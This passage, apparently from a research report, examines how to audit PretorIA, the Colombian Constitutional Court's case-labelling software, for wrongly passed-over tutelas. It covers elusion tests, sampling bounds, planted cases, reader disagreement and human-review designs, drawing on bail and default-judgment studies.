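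The Procuraduría has more points of contact with the process than any other outside body. It can insist, it sends delegates to the hearings, and it has powers to enforce the law on access to information. None of these powers clearly allows it to demand a sample of excluded rulings with their labels, which it would need to find missed cases.

### Discretion, secrecy and the Pretelt scandal

Claimants can do little about a selection error because the judges need not give reasons and nobody has a right to selection or an appeal. In 1996 the Court added that nobody can claim that refusing to select a case violates the parties' fundamental rights, which rules out a second tutela about the refusal. The 2015 rules also make the selection chamber's meetings and acts confidential, so a prisoner who suspected a software error would have no evidence of it.

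These rules don't obviously prevent an audit. An auditor would not reopen cases or ask the judges for their reasons, and PretorIA attaches its labels before the judges meet. But the Court could argue that confidentiality also covers preselection, and it would be interpreting its own rule.

Article 33 of Decree 2591 favours closer scrutiny, because the Court must review any tutela that the judges have not excluded within 30 days. Two judges must therefore formally exclude a tutela to keep it from review, even if neither has read it. The Court also set itself a demanding standard in a 2000 ruling, quoted by Jaramillo Sierra and Barreto Rozo, where it explained that the selecting judges receive summaries of all the tutelas that arrive. The Court would fall well short of that standard if software determined which rulings anyone read.

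Selection needed checking long before there was any software. Judges originally served on the selection chamber in alphabetical order, so an outsider could work out who would choose the cases. In 2007 the Court began drawing the pairs of judges by lot, partly to protect them from improper pressure. That did not prevent the Pretelt bribery scandal. Corrupt choices are hard to detect when judges give no reasons for choosing one case over thousands of others.

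The Court responded with the 2015 rules and their selection criteria. The ombudsman wanted to go further. His bill of the same year, published by Ámbito Jurídico, sought to stop judges from meeting one of the parties in private and to require officials to publish their insistences. He had reason to worry, since Jaramillo Sierra and Barreto Rozo had found that people sometimes approached a judge directly to ask him to insist. Ámbito Jurídico later reported that the bill passed the plenary of the House of Representatives in April 2016, but it is unclear whether it became law.

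These measures make it harder to favour a case improperly. They help much less when everyone has overlooked a case, because the judges cite criteria only for the cases they select. Software also creates a new opening for corruption, since somebody able to alter a classification rule could make a whole group of rulings harder to find without approaching a judge. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the risk is a good reason to record every change to the rules.

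### Rules on AI in the courts

In August 2024 the Constitutional Court decided T-323, a case about an autistic child's right to health. The appeal judge had used ChatGPT to support a ruling in the child's favour. The Court accepted this because the chatbot had not replaced the judge's own reasoning. According to Ámbito Jurídico's summary (2024), the Court warned that such tools can produce false or biased results. It said users should check the output and not rely on it alone when a person's legal position is at stake.

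T-323 does not directly cover PretorIA, because the ruling concerns generative AI and PretorIA, at least in its 2020 form, attaches labels and writes no text. The same principle would still make sense for selection, because staff should not rely on a PretorIA search as their only guide to which cases deserve attention. But only the Court could decide to apply that principle to itself.

The Superior Council of the Judiciary issued guidelines (PCSJA24-12243) in December 2024, after the ruling. According to the Blavatnik School of Government, they cover AI in general and are binding within the judicial branch, though they are not a statute. Under the guidelines, AI must not replace human reasoning, and its results must be explainable. Users must verify those results, disclose that they used AI and keep a detailed record.

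The Constitutional Court belongs to the judicial branch, so the guidelines appear to cover PretorIA. But PretorIA follows hand-written rules, so it may not count as AI under the guidelines, although the Court calls it AI. It is also unclear whether the Council could enforce the guidelines against the Constitutional Court in its judicial work. Saavedra and Upegui, writing before the guidelines existed, expected any rules on PretorIA to come from the Court itself.

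If the guidelines do apply, the duty to keep records could help an auditor most. A log of searches and opened files would show which rulings the staff never read. The duty to verify results would help less, because people verifying a search normally look only at the rulings it returned, and case 9 isn't among them.

In another case, the Constitutional Court held that the authorities had violated a claimant's right of access to public information by refusing to disclose the source code of a public health app. That ruling did not order the Court to publish anything of its own, but the access law also binds courts, so anyone who requests PretorIA's code can cite the Court's own reasoning. The Court might reply that a tool used in judicial work falls under exceptions that would not protect a health app.

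As of March 2026, Colombia had no statute specifically on AI in court proceedings, according to the Blavatnik School of Government. Earlier attempts had failed, and Bill 422 of 2025, a government proposal for comprehensive AI regulation, was still pending. In *Regulación adaptativa de la inteligencia artificial*, Correcha Ángel and Morales Rueda (2026) argue that legislation alone can't keep up with the technology and propose a national system of independent technical audits. Such a system would help the prisoner in case 9 only if its auditors could examine tools that courts use in their judicial work.

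### Does a labelling error violate anyone's rights?

There is a serious argument that PretorIA needs no special supervision. Saavedra and Upegui found that the 2020 design had no direct impact on individual rights. The software organised information already in the rulings, under categories the Court's staff had defined, and people would otherwise have done some of this sorting by hand. Nobody has a right to have their case selected, and by that stage the parties have had a ruling and a chance to appeal. Saavedra and Upegui argue that if a review later changes the outcome, the effect comes from the review, not the selection. They also did not think PretorIA made the process more opaque.

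This is largely convincing as long as people still read every ruling, because a missing label then mainly slows them down. The weakest step is separating selection from review, since the Court can't review a tutela it hasn't selected. Saavedra and Upegui themselves point out that some review decisions extend to people in the same situation who never filed a claim. If the Court misses case 5, other villages with the same kind of water licence may lose out too. Saavedra and Upegui therefore recommended watching how staff used PretorIA once it was in operation.

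Their reasoning would no longer hold if PretorIA determined which rulings people read, whether by filtering them, ranking them for staff who stop partway down the list, or suggesting a few priority cases. Claimants would still have no right to selection, but Article 33 gives the choice to two judges, and they would not really be making it for rulings that the software had kept from them and their staff. A gap in one of the software's rules could also put a whole group at a disadvantage, such as prisoners whose rulings mention vans instead of health. A switch to machine learning would also weaken the argument, because staff would no longer write the rules, but this would matter much less if they still read everything.

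PretorIA's search becomes a filter if staff stop reading the rulings it does not return. Published accounts from 2026 conflict on whether this has already happened. The change would not require new software or a vote of the full Court, and inspecting the source code would not reveal it because the code would stay the same.

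## How can an audit find cases that were wrongly passed over?

If staff read only the rulings that a PretorIA search returns, nobody at the Court knows whether the others deserved attention. To find out, an auditor needs people to read some of the others. Deciding which ones and how many is hard, because deserving cases are so rare that a random sample of ordinary size will usually contain none.

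### Why misses stay hidden

Statisticians use the term *selective labels* when people learn the right answer only for cases that an earlier decision let through. (A "label" here is the right answer for a case, not a category such as "health" that PretorIA attaches.) The same problem arises in hospitals, where doctors find out for certain whether a patient has a disease only if they order the definitive test, which they do mostly for patients who already look ill. If they judge a diagnostic model by those patients alone, its score may be badly wrong for everyone else. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on detecting acute heart disease, credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising the problem for machine learning in 2017, but medical researchers had described it as "verification bias" in 1983.

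Other screening systems have the same problem. Staff at a child-protection hotline observe the outcome only for the reports they decide to take up, an example that *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) uses in its simulations. Research funders never return to the proposals they screen out, even the good ones, but reviewers can still reject a weak proposal that gets through. *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (2026) therefore treats recall as the main measure of a screening tool.

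For tutelas, the equivalent mistake would be to test PretorIA against the cases the Court selected in the past. If the Court had never selected a claim like the prisoner's in case 9, where a refusal of dialysis looked like a dispute over prison vans, the tool could miss every such claim and still get a perfect score. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) explains that the standard statistical corrections for a skewed sample often fail here, even when the data contain everything the decision-maker saw. Those corrections usually give extra weight to observed cases that resemble the unobserved ones, which is impossible if no observed case resembles them. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that the problem is worse if the judge relied on information outside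 the data.

Having several decision-makers helps somewhat, because one may let through a kind of case that another blocks. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses such differences to estimate how well a model would do on all cases, including those not selected, but says that some of the assumptions required are too strong. The Constitutional Court draws a new pair of selecting judges each month, so a researcher could compare the pairs. But if every pair starts from the same PretorIA search, none of them will see a case the search missed.

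As long as a court has kept a copy of an excluded ruling, a qualified reader can go back to it and judge whether it should have been selected. This gives courts a big advantage over hospitals, which can't go back and test a patient who went home last year.

Changing criteria also hide misses, as do garbled scans and unusual wording, which defeat PretorIA's rules. Suppose the Court decides this year to look for disputes over a new kind of water licence, like the one in case 5. Last year's labels have no such category, and the old test rulings contain no examples of it. PretorIA could keep scoring 95 per cent on the old test while missing every case of the new kind. Saavedra and Upegui note that the labels tend to change with the Court's needs, so people have to label new rulings periodically.

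### Elusion tests

American litigators have long dealt with a similar problem. In a civil case, each side must hand over relevant documents, and a company may hold hundreds of thousands of emails. Its lawyers search them by keyword or with a trained classifier, and the other side wants to know what they missed. A common check is an elusion test, in which reviewers read a random sample of the documents the lawyers don't intend to hand over. Elusion is the percentage of all these rejected documents that are relevant.

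The closest parallel to PretorIA is *City of Rockford*, a case in which the parties had agreed on a plain keyword search. Such a search resembles PretorIA's hand-written rules more than a trained classifier does. The judge still required an elusion test and found the burden reasonable, according to e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)*.

A court could adapt the test as follows:

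1. Freeze the rules and searches, and record which version was in use.
2. List every file from the period that nobody brought forward.
3. Draw a random sample from that list.
4. Have qualified people read the full rulings, mixed with some that staff did bring forward, without telling them which are which.
5. Count the misses and calculate how many the whole list could contain.
6. Put any missed case before the selecting judges while there is still time.

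An audit has to sample the excluded files. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that reading selected files, however many, cannot put an upper limit on the number of misses. The proof compares two courts with identical selected files, where none of the excluded files deserved attention in one court and all of them did in the other. An auditor who reads only selected files sees the same thing in both courts and must write the same report. Without further assumptions, the auditor therefore can't rule out that every excluded file is a miss.

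Freezing the rules matters for a similar reason. If the technical team repairs the rules to catch the cases they missed in the sample, the rules will do well on that sample even if they do poorly on other cases. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore require a fresh sample for each new version, unless the auditors planned for repeated testing from the start.

A patent dispute shows how an elusion test can mislead. In *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC* (2023), published by FindLaw, Deal Genius read 2,397 of the 590,706 documents in its discarded pile and found two that were relevant. O2COOL then proposed a narrower search, for documents containing "neck", "fan" and either of two surnames. It returned 28 documents, all of them relevant and none of them in the sample. The special master, a lawyer the court had appointed to manage the dispute, later calculated that the sample's elusion rate was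 0.08 per cent. At that rate, the pile, which had by then grown to 662,502 documents, would contain about 530 relevant ones.

The special master took the 28 finds as a reason to doubt the elusion test and ordered Deal Genius to review the results of another search. But a properly drawn sample of 2,397 had about an 89 per cent chance of containing none of those 28 documents. The estimate of 530 was very rough, because two finds in a sample of that size are consistent with about 70 to about 2,000 relevant documents in the pile. The test may have been done well, but it was a poor way to look for something so rare. A search based on a good guess about what was missing found far more with much less reading.

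### A month of 100,000 files

Suppose a court receives 100,000 files in a month and brings 2,000 of them forward. An auditor draws 300 of the other 98,000 at random, and readers find no misses, meaning files that were wrongly passed over. Under a rule of thumb called the rule of three, the highest plausible miss rate, with 95 per cent confidence, is about 3 divided by the number of files read. Here that is 3/300, or 1 per cent, which allows for up to 980 misses among the 98,000 files. The exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/300), gives the miss rate at which a random sample of 300 would have a one-in-twenty chance of containing no misses. That rate allows for a little over 970.

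The court could report that at least 99 per cent of its exclusions were right and still have missed most of the deserving cases. At the Constitutional Court's 2019 rate, only about 65 files in a month like this would lead to a decision, so an upper limit of 980 misses is too high to be useful. Even if the 2,000 files brought forward included 65 deserving cases, 980 more among the rest would mean a recall of 6 per cent. The auditor's clean sample is consistent with that and also with a recall of 100 per cent.

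The same sample size can work well where relevant items are common. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give the example of a tool that flags 30,000 of 100,000 sentences for review. Readers check 300 of the unflagged sentences and find nothing relevant, so the tool missed at most 853 relevant sentences. They also check 500 flagged sentences and find 100 relevant ones, so at least 4,983 of the flagged sentences are relevant. Together, the two samples establish a recall of at least 85 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Recall is high because 853 possible misses are few compared with the thousands of relevant sentences the tool found.

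A court might instead ask how many excluded files an auditor must read to be fairly sure of finding at least one miss if there are, say, ten. If the auditor reads a share *s* of the excluded files, each miss has a chance of 1 − *s* of staying out of the sample, and the chance that all ten stay out is about (1 − *s*)^10. For a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one, that figure has to fall to 0.05, so *s* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26 per cent, which is about 25,400 files. At 21 rulings a day, the pace implied by the publicity for the Prometea trial, auditing one month would take about 1,200 days of work.

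| Excluded files read at random | Misses still possible if readers find none (95% confidence) | Chance of finding at least one miss if there are ten |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | About 970 | 3% |
| 2,399 | About 120 | 22% |
| 4,400 | About 65 | 37% |
| 25,400 | 9 | 95% |

A sample of 2,399 is traditional in document review. It is large enough to estimate elusion to within 2 percentage points, as *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) explains, and practitioners became fixated on it. But 2 per cent of 98,000 files is 1,960, about thirty times the number of cases the court would take up. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that vendors and commentators have grossly exaggerated how accurately samples can measure recall, and that quoting a margin of error makes the estimates look more precise than they are.

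Choosing the files more cleverly can't remove the problem. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also prove a minimum amount of reading for any audit, including one whose readers choose each file based on what they have already found. For the invented month, an audit that could rule out ten or more misses, with a 5 per cent risk of error in either direction, would still need to read about 8,800 excluded files on average if there were no misses.

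That minimum applies to an auditor who makes no assumptions about where the misses are. An auditor who suspects that the rules fail on prisoners' claims can search for rulings that mention both a prison and a clinic, and may find several misses in an afternoon. O2COOL found its 28 documents this way. Such misses would prove that the tool has a fault, but a search that found none wouldn't prove the tool sound, since the misses might all be in claims of another kind, such as pensions.

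Reading a small random sample of cases is still worthwhile. A sample of 300 would probably reveal a catastrophic fault, such as a batch of 2,000 deserving cases that never loaded, but it can't show that the court is finding nearly all of a few dozen deserving cases.

### Testing the labels

An auditor who reads a few thousand rulings can learn much more by testing PretorIA's labels than by testing the final choice of cases, because many rulings concern a child or a refused treatment but very few deserve review. Readers will also agree more easily on whether a claimant is in prison than on whether his case should go to the Constitutional Court.

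The auditor draws rulings at random from everything the court received, and people label them without seeing PretorIA's answers. Recall for a label is the share of the rulings that people gave it to which PretorIA gave it as well. If the true recall is around 90 per cent and the auditor wants to estimate it to within 5 points, the usual formula is:

1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 138

This is the number of *true examples*, meaning rulings that should have the label. If one ruling in ten should have it, the auditor needs about 1,400 randomly chosen rulings to get 138 examples. For rarer labels, the auditor needs far more rulings. The Court's team began with about 2,500 hand-labelled rulings, which would be plenty for some labels but far too few for others.

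| Share of rulings that should have the label | True examples in 2,500 rulings | Margin around a recall of 90% | Rulings needed for a margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 250 | 4 points | 1,400 |
| 5% | 125 | 5 points | 2,800 |
| 1% | 25 | 12 points | 13,800 |

The 12-point margin is approximate, since it allows for a recall of 102 per cent, which is impossible. An exact calculation suits such small numbers better. If PretorIA found 23 of 25 true examples, its recall for that label could plausibly be anywhere from 74 to 99 per cent. An average over all labels would hide this uncertainty because common labels would dominate the average, and the rare ones may matter most to people in unusual situations.

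An auditor can collect examples of a rare label with less work. To test a label for prisoners' claims, the auditor could take rulings in which the prison authority is a party, whatever words the judge used to describe the dispute. This sample would include Case 9. It would leave out prisoners who sued somebody else, such as an insurer, so the result would apply only to claims against the prison authority.

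The team must also test the rules on rulings it did not use to write them. It is unclear whether the 2,500 rulings meet this condition. If they do not, any score based on them would be too high, because the team would already have adjusted the rules to fit them.

### Comparing two searches

An audit can estimate how many deserving cases a court has missed by using the method biologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and then count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The audit needs two separate ways of searching, or channels, such as a PretorIA search and a group of interns who work through the same files without it.

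Suppose PretorIA finds 60 deserving cases and the interns find 40, including 30 that PretorIA also found. PretorIA has then found 75 per cent of the interns' cases. If it also found 75 per cent of all deserving cases, there are 80 in total (60 × 40 ÷ 30). Together, PretorIA and the interns found 70 different cases, so both missed about 10. Even in ideal conditions, this estimate is rough, with a margin of about 10 either way.

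The calculation assumes that the channels are independent, meaning that PretorIA is no more likely to find a case the interns found than any other. In practice, that is doubtful, because both find clearly written rulings more easily than rulings like case 9. If they tend to miss the same cases, the audit undercounts the misses and the tool looks better than it is. Suppose both miss another 40 deserving cases because of how they are worded. The two lists stay the same, so the estimate is still 80 and the auditor still reports 10 misses, but the true number of misses is 50.

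Channels that specialise in different kinds of case cause the opposite error. If PretorIA's users look mainly for health cases and the interns mainly for breaches of precedent, the lists might share only 10 cases. The formula would then give a total of 240, even if the real total was 100.

The best second channel uses different evidence from the first. Two keyword searches of the same badly scanned text would miss the same cases. Petitions from the public would be a better comparison because claimants know what happened to them, however the judge described it, though people with lawyers send more petitions. Officials submit insistences only for cases the Court has already refused. These are useful leads, but they can't be used in the formula, which requires some overlap with the Court's selections.

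*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) tests a more elaborate version for document review. The method estimates how many relevant documents remain unfound and uses that estimate to decide when reviewers can stop. It worked well in a large simulation study, but only with a sampling strategy designed for it, because the estimators don't suit the ordinary review process. A court therefore couldn't simply apply the formula to its staff's existing lists.

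Two channels can also find more cases than one, even if the estimate is poor. *A Study of Prior Case Retrieval* (2026) tested software that ranks earlier Indian cases by their relevance to a new one. One ranking found 408 relevant pairs of cases. Combining it with a second ranking, which considered each passage's role, such as facts or precedent, raised the total to 492. The combination improved the results for 85 queries but worsened them for 36.

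The same study recorded the stage at which each failed query went wrong. Of the 237 queries, 38 failed. In 10 of these the initial search didn't find the relevant case, in 7 the software found the case but discarded it while shortening the list, and in 21 it ranked the case too low at the end. A court could keep a similar tally of the misses it discovers, recording whether the scan, the rule, the search or the human reader caused each one. Each cause needs a different repair. Better scanners, for example, won't help if staff are ignoring good search results.

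### Planted and reworded cases

Auditors can make up for the shortage of deserving cases by adding known ones. They take rulings that experts agree deserve attention, put copies into a test version of the system along with ordinary files, and check which ones it selects. They use a test version so that a planted file doesn't take a real claimant's place. Files that the Court selected after an insistence would be particularly good candidates, since an earlier pair of judges had passed them over.

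If the tool finds 54 of 60 planted cases, its recall on them is 90 per cent, with a plausible range of about 80 to 96. Measuring this would take little effort. But the figure covers only the planted cases, which aren't a random sample of everything the court ought to find, because they are old selected cases that somebody had already noticed.

The result also depends heavily on how difficult the planted cases are. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), researchers planted false citations in legal texts and measured how many AI models caught. The models caught nearly all the citations that named the wrong case, but did much worse when a citation named the right case and pointed to the wrong place in it. On court opinions, individual models caught between 36.5 and 60.6 per cent of these hardest errors. No model had both a high catch rate on them and few false alarms. An auditor who planted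 only obvious cases could therefore give a poor tool an excellent score, so auditors should plant cases at several levels of difficulty and report a separate result for each.

Rewording is a more systematic way to vary the difficulty. The auditor takes a ruling the tool handles correctly and changes the language but not the facts. The invented rule for "treatment refused" looks for *refused*, *denied* or *rejected*, so it correctly labels a sentence saying that the insurer refused the drug. Four variants give a much worse result:

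| Variant | Label attached? |
|---|---|
| The insurer denied the child the drug. | Yes |
| The insurer declined to pay for the drug. | No |
| The insurer would not authorise the drug. | No |
| The insurer re1used the drug. (scanning error) | No |

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe two ways to score such a test. One is the average share of variants that escape, which here is three out of four. The other, stricter measure is the share of cases for which at least one variant escapes, and by that measure the rule fails completely on this case. The auditor must choose how to produce the variants before the test, and the result applies only to the kind of change that method makes. For example, a tool that handles every misspelling may still miss a ruling worded like case 9.

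The people who wrote the rules shouldn't write the variants, because they are likely to think of the same phrases. Judges and clerks from different regions could each describe the same set of facts in their own words, which would produce more realistic variety. The technical team could use the failures to improve the rules, and the next test could use a second set of variants that the team hasn't seen.

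### Errors by region, claimant and document quality

A tool with an overall recall of 90 per cent may have a recall of 95 per cent for most claimants but only 50 per cent for a small group. An auditor should therefore compare results across groups, starting with court region, claimant type and document quality.

Document quality is the easiest to test. The auditor compares the extracted text with the original page and counts the lost words, then checks whether labels are missing more often on bad scans. At the Zacatecas prosecutors' office, technical staff do a similar check every quarter, comparing the digital entries in the case database with the physical files. Scanning problems may affect few rulings now that the Constitutional Court rarely accepts paper, but those rulings may come disproportionately from places with poor internet connections, so some regions would be affected more than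 others.

Sobrino and colleagues made such comparisons for the Zacatecas ranking tool. The precision of the weekly list varied between municipalities. It was fairly stable in the city of Zacatecas, which has the most cases, and more erratic in smaller municipalities. Results by type of crime were more even, with property damage the main exception. They suspect that differences in caseload and procedure explain much of the variation, but conclude that the office should keep monitoring fairness rather than assume it.

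Small groups can be expected to give erratic results even if the tool treats everyone alike. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 90 per cent recall in one region and 80 per cent in another, an auditor needs about 200 true examples from each. If the label applies to one ruling in ten, that means reading about 2,000 randomly chosen rulings per region. Colombia has 32 departments plus Bogotá, so a full comparison would take about 66,000 readings. A sensible auditor would choose a few comparisons in advance, because comparing every region using small samples would make some region look badly treated by chance alone.

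Planting test cases takes less work here too. The auditor can keep the facts the same and change only the region, the claimant or the quality of the scan. If the tool labels the case when the claimant is a pensioner but not when the claimant is a prisoner, the difference can't come from the caseload.

### When experts disagree about what was missed

All these calculations depend on the readers' answers being correct. But readers must use judgment to decide whether a ruling raises a new legal question or a need is urgent, and they may be no more consistent than the tool.

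An auditor would be unwise to let a single reader decide which tutelas the Court should have considered, because another reader may judge the same cases differently. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, examined more than 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. In matched cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76 per cent of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55 per cent of the time. Some of this disagreement may be reasonable, because the cases were similar only in the recorded data. The researchers checked a sample of decisions that no simple rule could explain and traced all of them to data errors, charges in other counties or details missing from the database. Deciding bail is also different from selecting cases.

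Auditors usually rely on blind double labelling. Two people read each ruling without knowing what the tool did or what the other person thought. A third person settles their disagreements, and the auditor keeps all the original answers.

The auditor then needs to score how well the readers agreed, and a simple percentage is misleading when deserving cases are rare. Suppose two readers each pick 20 of the same 1,000 rulings and have 10 picks in common. They agree on those 10 and on 970 rejections, or 98 per cent of the rulings, yet each reader rejected half of the other's choices. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. Two people picking 20 rulings each at random would agree on about 96.1 per cent of them, so kappa is (98 − 96.1) ÷ (100 − 96.1), or about 0.49. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

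Disagreement on this scale can greatly change a tool's measured recall. The two readers picked 30 different rulings between them. Suppose the tool brought forward 14 of these, including all 10 that both readers chose. Its recall is 100 per cent if only the agreed cases count as deserving, but 47 per cent if one reader's vote is enough. The audit should report both figures. The court would then need to decide whether a case that only one competent lawyer considers important should reach the judges. For preselection it probably should, since the judges can still turn it down.

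Readers' mistakes also weaken the sampling results. If readers recognise only 80 per cent of deserving cases, the upper limit on misses implied by a clean sample of 300 rises from 980 to about 1,225. False alarms distort the results even more when real misses are rare. If readers wrongly marked one excluded ruling in a thousand as deserving, they would find 98 false misses among 98,000 files, far more than the ten real ones. Every apparent miss therefore needs another reading before it is counted.

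*Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026) examined how disagreement among experts relates to software errors. Legal experts and AI models looked for passages in French court decisions that applied an article of the Civil Code without naming it. Seven of the nine models gave significantly more false positives on passages that had divided the experts. Errors on such passages may reflect the vagueness of the question as much as flaws in the software. The researchers found a similar tendency in the passages the models missed, but they had only 25 items to test, too few for a firm result.

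Testing a tool only on rulings that experts agree about is risky for tutelas, because the experts can all be wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose a similar method for selective labels, using consistent expert decisions to fill in the missing answers. But if every clerk takes case 9 for a quarrel about prison vans, they will all agree that it doesn't deserve review. An auditor could guard against such shared mistakes by including readers who know the subject from different experience, such as a prison doctor or a lawyer who represents prisoners.

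## Does human review catch the tool's mistakes?

Auditors examine a selection tool only occasionally, so between audits a court relies on the tool's users to notice its errors. Whether they can do so depends largely on which files they see and whether they see the tool's output before or after reading them.

### Four ways to arrange the review

In the invented docket of ten rulings, the software's list of five included case 1, a routine complaint about a postponed appointment. It left out case 9, the prisoner's dialysis claim that looked like a dispute over vans. A good reviewer would remove case 1 and add case 9. The table compares four ways of organising her work. The last column applies each to a court that receives 100,000 files in a month and whose software puts forward 2,000 of them.

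| Arrangement | What the reviewer does | Can she reject case 1? | Can she restore case 9? | Files read in a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlist only | Reads the files the tool put forward | Yes | No | 2,000 |
| Output first | Reads every file with the tool's labels or ranking in view | Yes | Yes, unless the output puts her off | 100,000 |
| File first | Reads every file, records her view, then sees the output | Yes | Yes | 100,000 |
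| Second reader | Reads the shortlist, while a colleague reads a random 300 of the other files | Yes | Only if case 9 is among the 300 | 2,300 |

A reviewer who gets every file with the tool's output attached can restore case 9, but she knows before she reads the ruling that the tool gave it no health label. If she has only two minutes for it, she may see the word "vans" and move on.

Reading the file first forces the reviewer to form a view before the tool's output can influence it. The court also gets a record of her initial view, so it can check how often the output changed her mind and whether the change was for the better. The drawback is that the tool doesn't reduce the reading and only provides a second opinion.

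A second reader costs little, and checking a sample of 300 files can reveal large faults in the tool. But the sample has only about a 1 in 330 chance of including any particular excluded file, so it is a poor way to recover case 9.

Staff at Colombia's Constitutional Court still reviewed each case individually in March 2026, according to the Blavatnik School of Government. It is unclear whether they see PretorIA's labels before reading a ruling (output-first review) or after (file-first review).

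### A field trial with 1,891 bail cases

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude in their 2026 review that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges. They also find no evidence of widespread automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without enough independent checking. They rely heavily on the first randomised trial of a risk score in a working court, which covered 1,891 cases and, they write, produced a null result. The results in the trial's own publications are more complicated.

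*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Soon after an arrest there, a court commissioner (called a judge in the research papers) either releases the defendant on a signature bond, which is a promise to return, or sets cash bail. Court employees calculated the assessment for every case from the defendant's age and criminal history, and a formula turned its scores into a recommendation. The judge received a printout of the results only if the case number ended in an even digit. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job and family.

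This comes closest to output-first review. There was no shortlist, because every defendant appeared before the judge whatever the tool recommended.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) used interim data from the trial to compare the judge's decisions with the tool's recommendations, including recommendations the judge never saw.

| | Recommendation hidden (943 cases) | Recommendation shown (948 cases) |
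|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched it | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Tool recommended cash bail, judge chose a signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Tool recommended a signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge's decision matched the tool's recommendation about 70 per cent of the time even when the judge had not seen it. Showing the judge the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who received the recommendations followed them 70 per cent of the time, but that figure matches the rate of agreement when the judge had not seen them.

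Used alone, the tool would have been harsher than the judge and imposed more unnecessary cash bail. When the printout recommended cash bail, the judge rejected the advice in 162 of 335 cases, or 48 per cent. But the judge disagreed with the tool even more often when its recommendation was hidden, choosing a signature bond in 195 of the 344 cases where it would have advised cash bail, or 57 per cent. Seeing the advice may therefore have made the judge slightly more likely to impose unnecessary cash bail, the tool's typical mistake. It did not make the decisions harsher overall, since 705 defendants in each group received a signature bond.

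Measuring whether the decisions became more accurate was harder, because nobody can observe how a defendant who got cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Random allocation offers a way round this, because it should make the share of defendants who would have returned to court on a signature bond about the same in both groups. Each of these defendants got either a signature bond, which was the right decision, or cash bail, which was unnecessary. So if one group has a smaller share of these correct releases, it must have a correspondingly larger share of unnecessary bail.

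In the counts that Imai and colleagues published, 51.6 per cent of defendants got a signature bond and came back to court when the recommendation was hidden from the judge, compared with 51.1 per cent when the judge saw it. This implies about 0.6 points more unnecessary bail with the tool. The share of defendants who got a signature bond and then failed to appear was 23.1 per cent when the recommendation was hidden and 23.3 per cent when it was shown. Together, these changes amount to roughly 0.8 points more errors with the tool, a difference small enough to be chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues, using a more refined version of the same method, found no significant change in accuracy and no sign that the judge was particularly good at identifying which recommendations to overrule.

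The complete data led to a similar result. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that the tool moved decisions towards its recommendations by a modest but statistically significant amount. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, 45 per cent received a signature bond when the commissioner had the printout, compared with 58 per cent when the commissioner did not. But among all defendants, 28 per cent of those in the printout group and 27 per cent of the others were involved in new criminal activity, which is no real difference, so the "null result" is about outcomes rather than decisions.

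Griffin and colleagues suspect that the tool sorted defendants poorly by risk, and they estimate that only about 5 per cent of defendants would behave differently because of bail. If they are right, the trial was a weak test of human review, since even a commissioner who caught every bad recommendation could have changed few outcomes.

In a hearing described by PBS Wisconsin, the prosecution wanted $300 in cash bail and the defence wanted a signature bond. The commissioner called it "a close call" and said he would go along with the tool's assessment. That may be a reasonable way to break a tie, but in a court with many close calls, the tool's assessment would determine the outcome of many cases.

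In a December memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that from 3 January 2020 staff would print the assessment for every eligible defendant in custody. The county did not wait for the results, and the final report came four years later. The change also removed the comparison group the county needed to tell whether the assessment influenced decision-makers or they would have made the same decisions without it.

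Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the facts of each case to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024. It set unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. This result is weak evidence about the language models of 2026.

### Reviewing default judgments in Los Angeles

If a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the court can give the plaintiff a default judgment. Defendants respond in only 6 per cent of debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. As in the preselection of tutelas, usually nobody argues the other side, so court staff have to find most faults in the claims themselves.

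In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) first examined how well this review worked without AI. They had three law students check each of 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. About 4 per cent had a major defect that should have prevented judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over. The 188 included a random sample of 92 requests for judgment, of which six had major defects, and the court had rejected none of them. The court's attorneys spend an average of four minutes per case checking more than a dozen legal requirements in files of about 55 pages.

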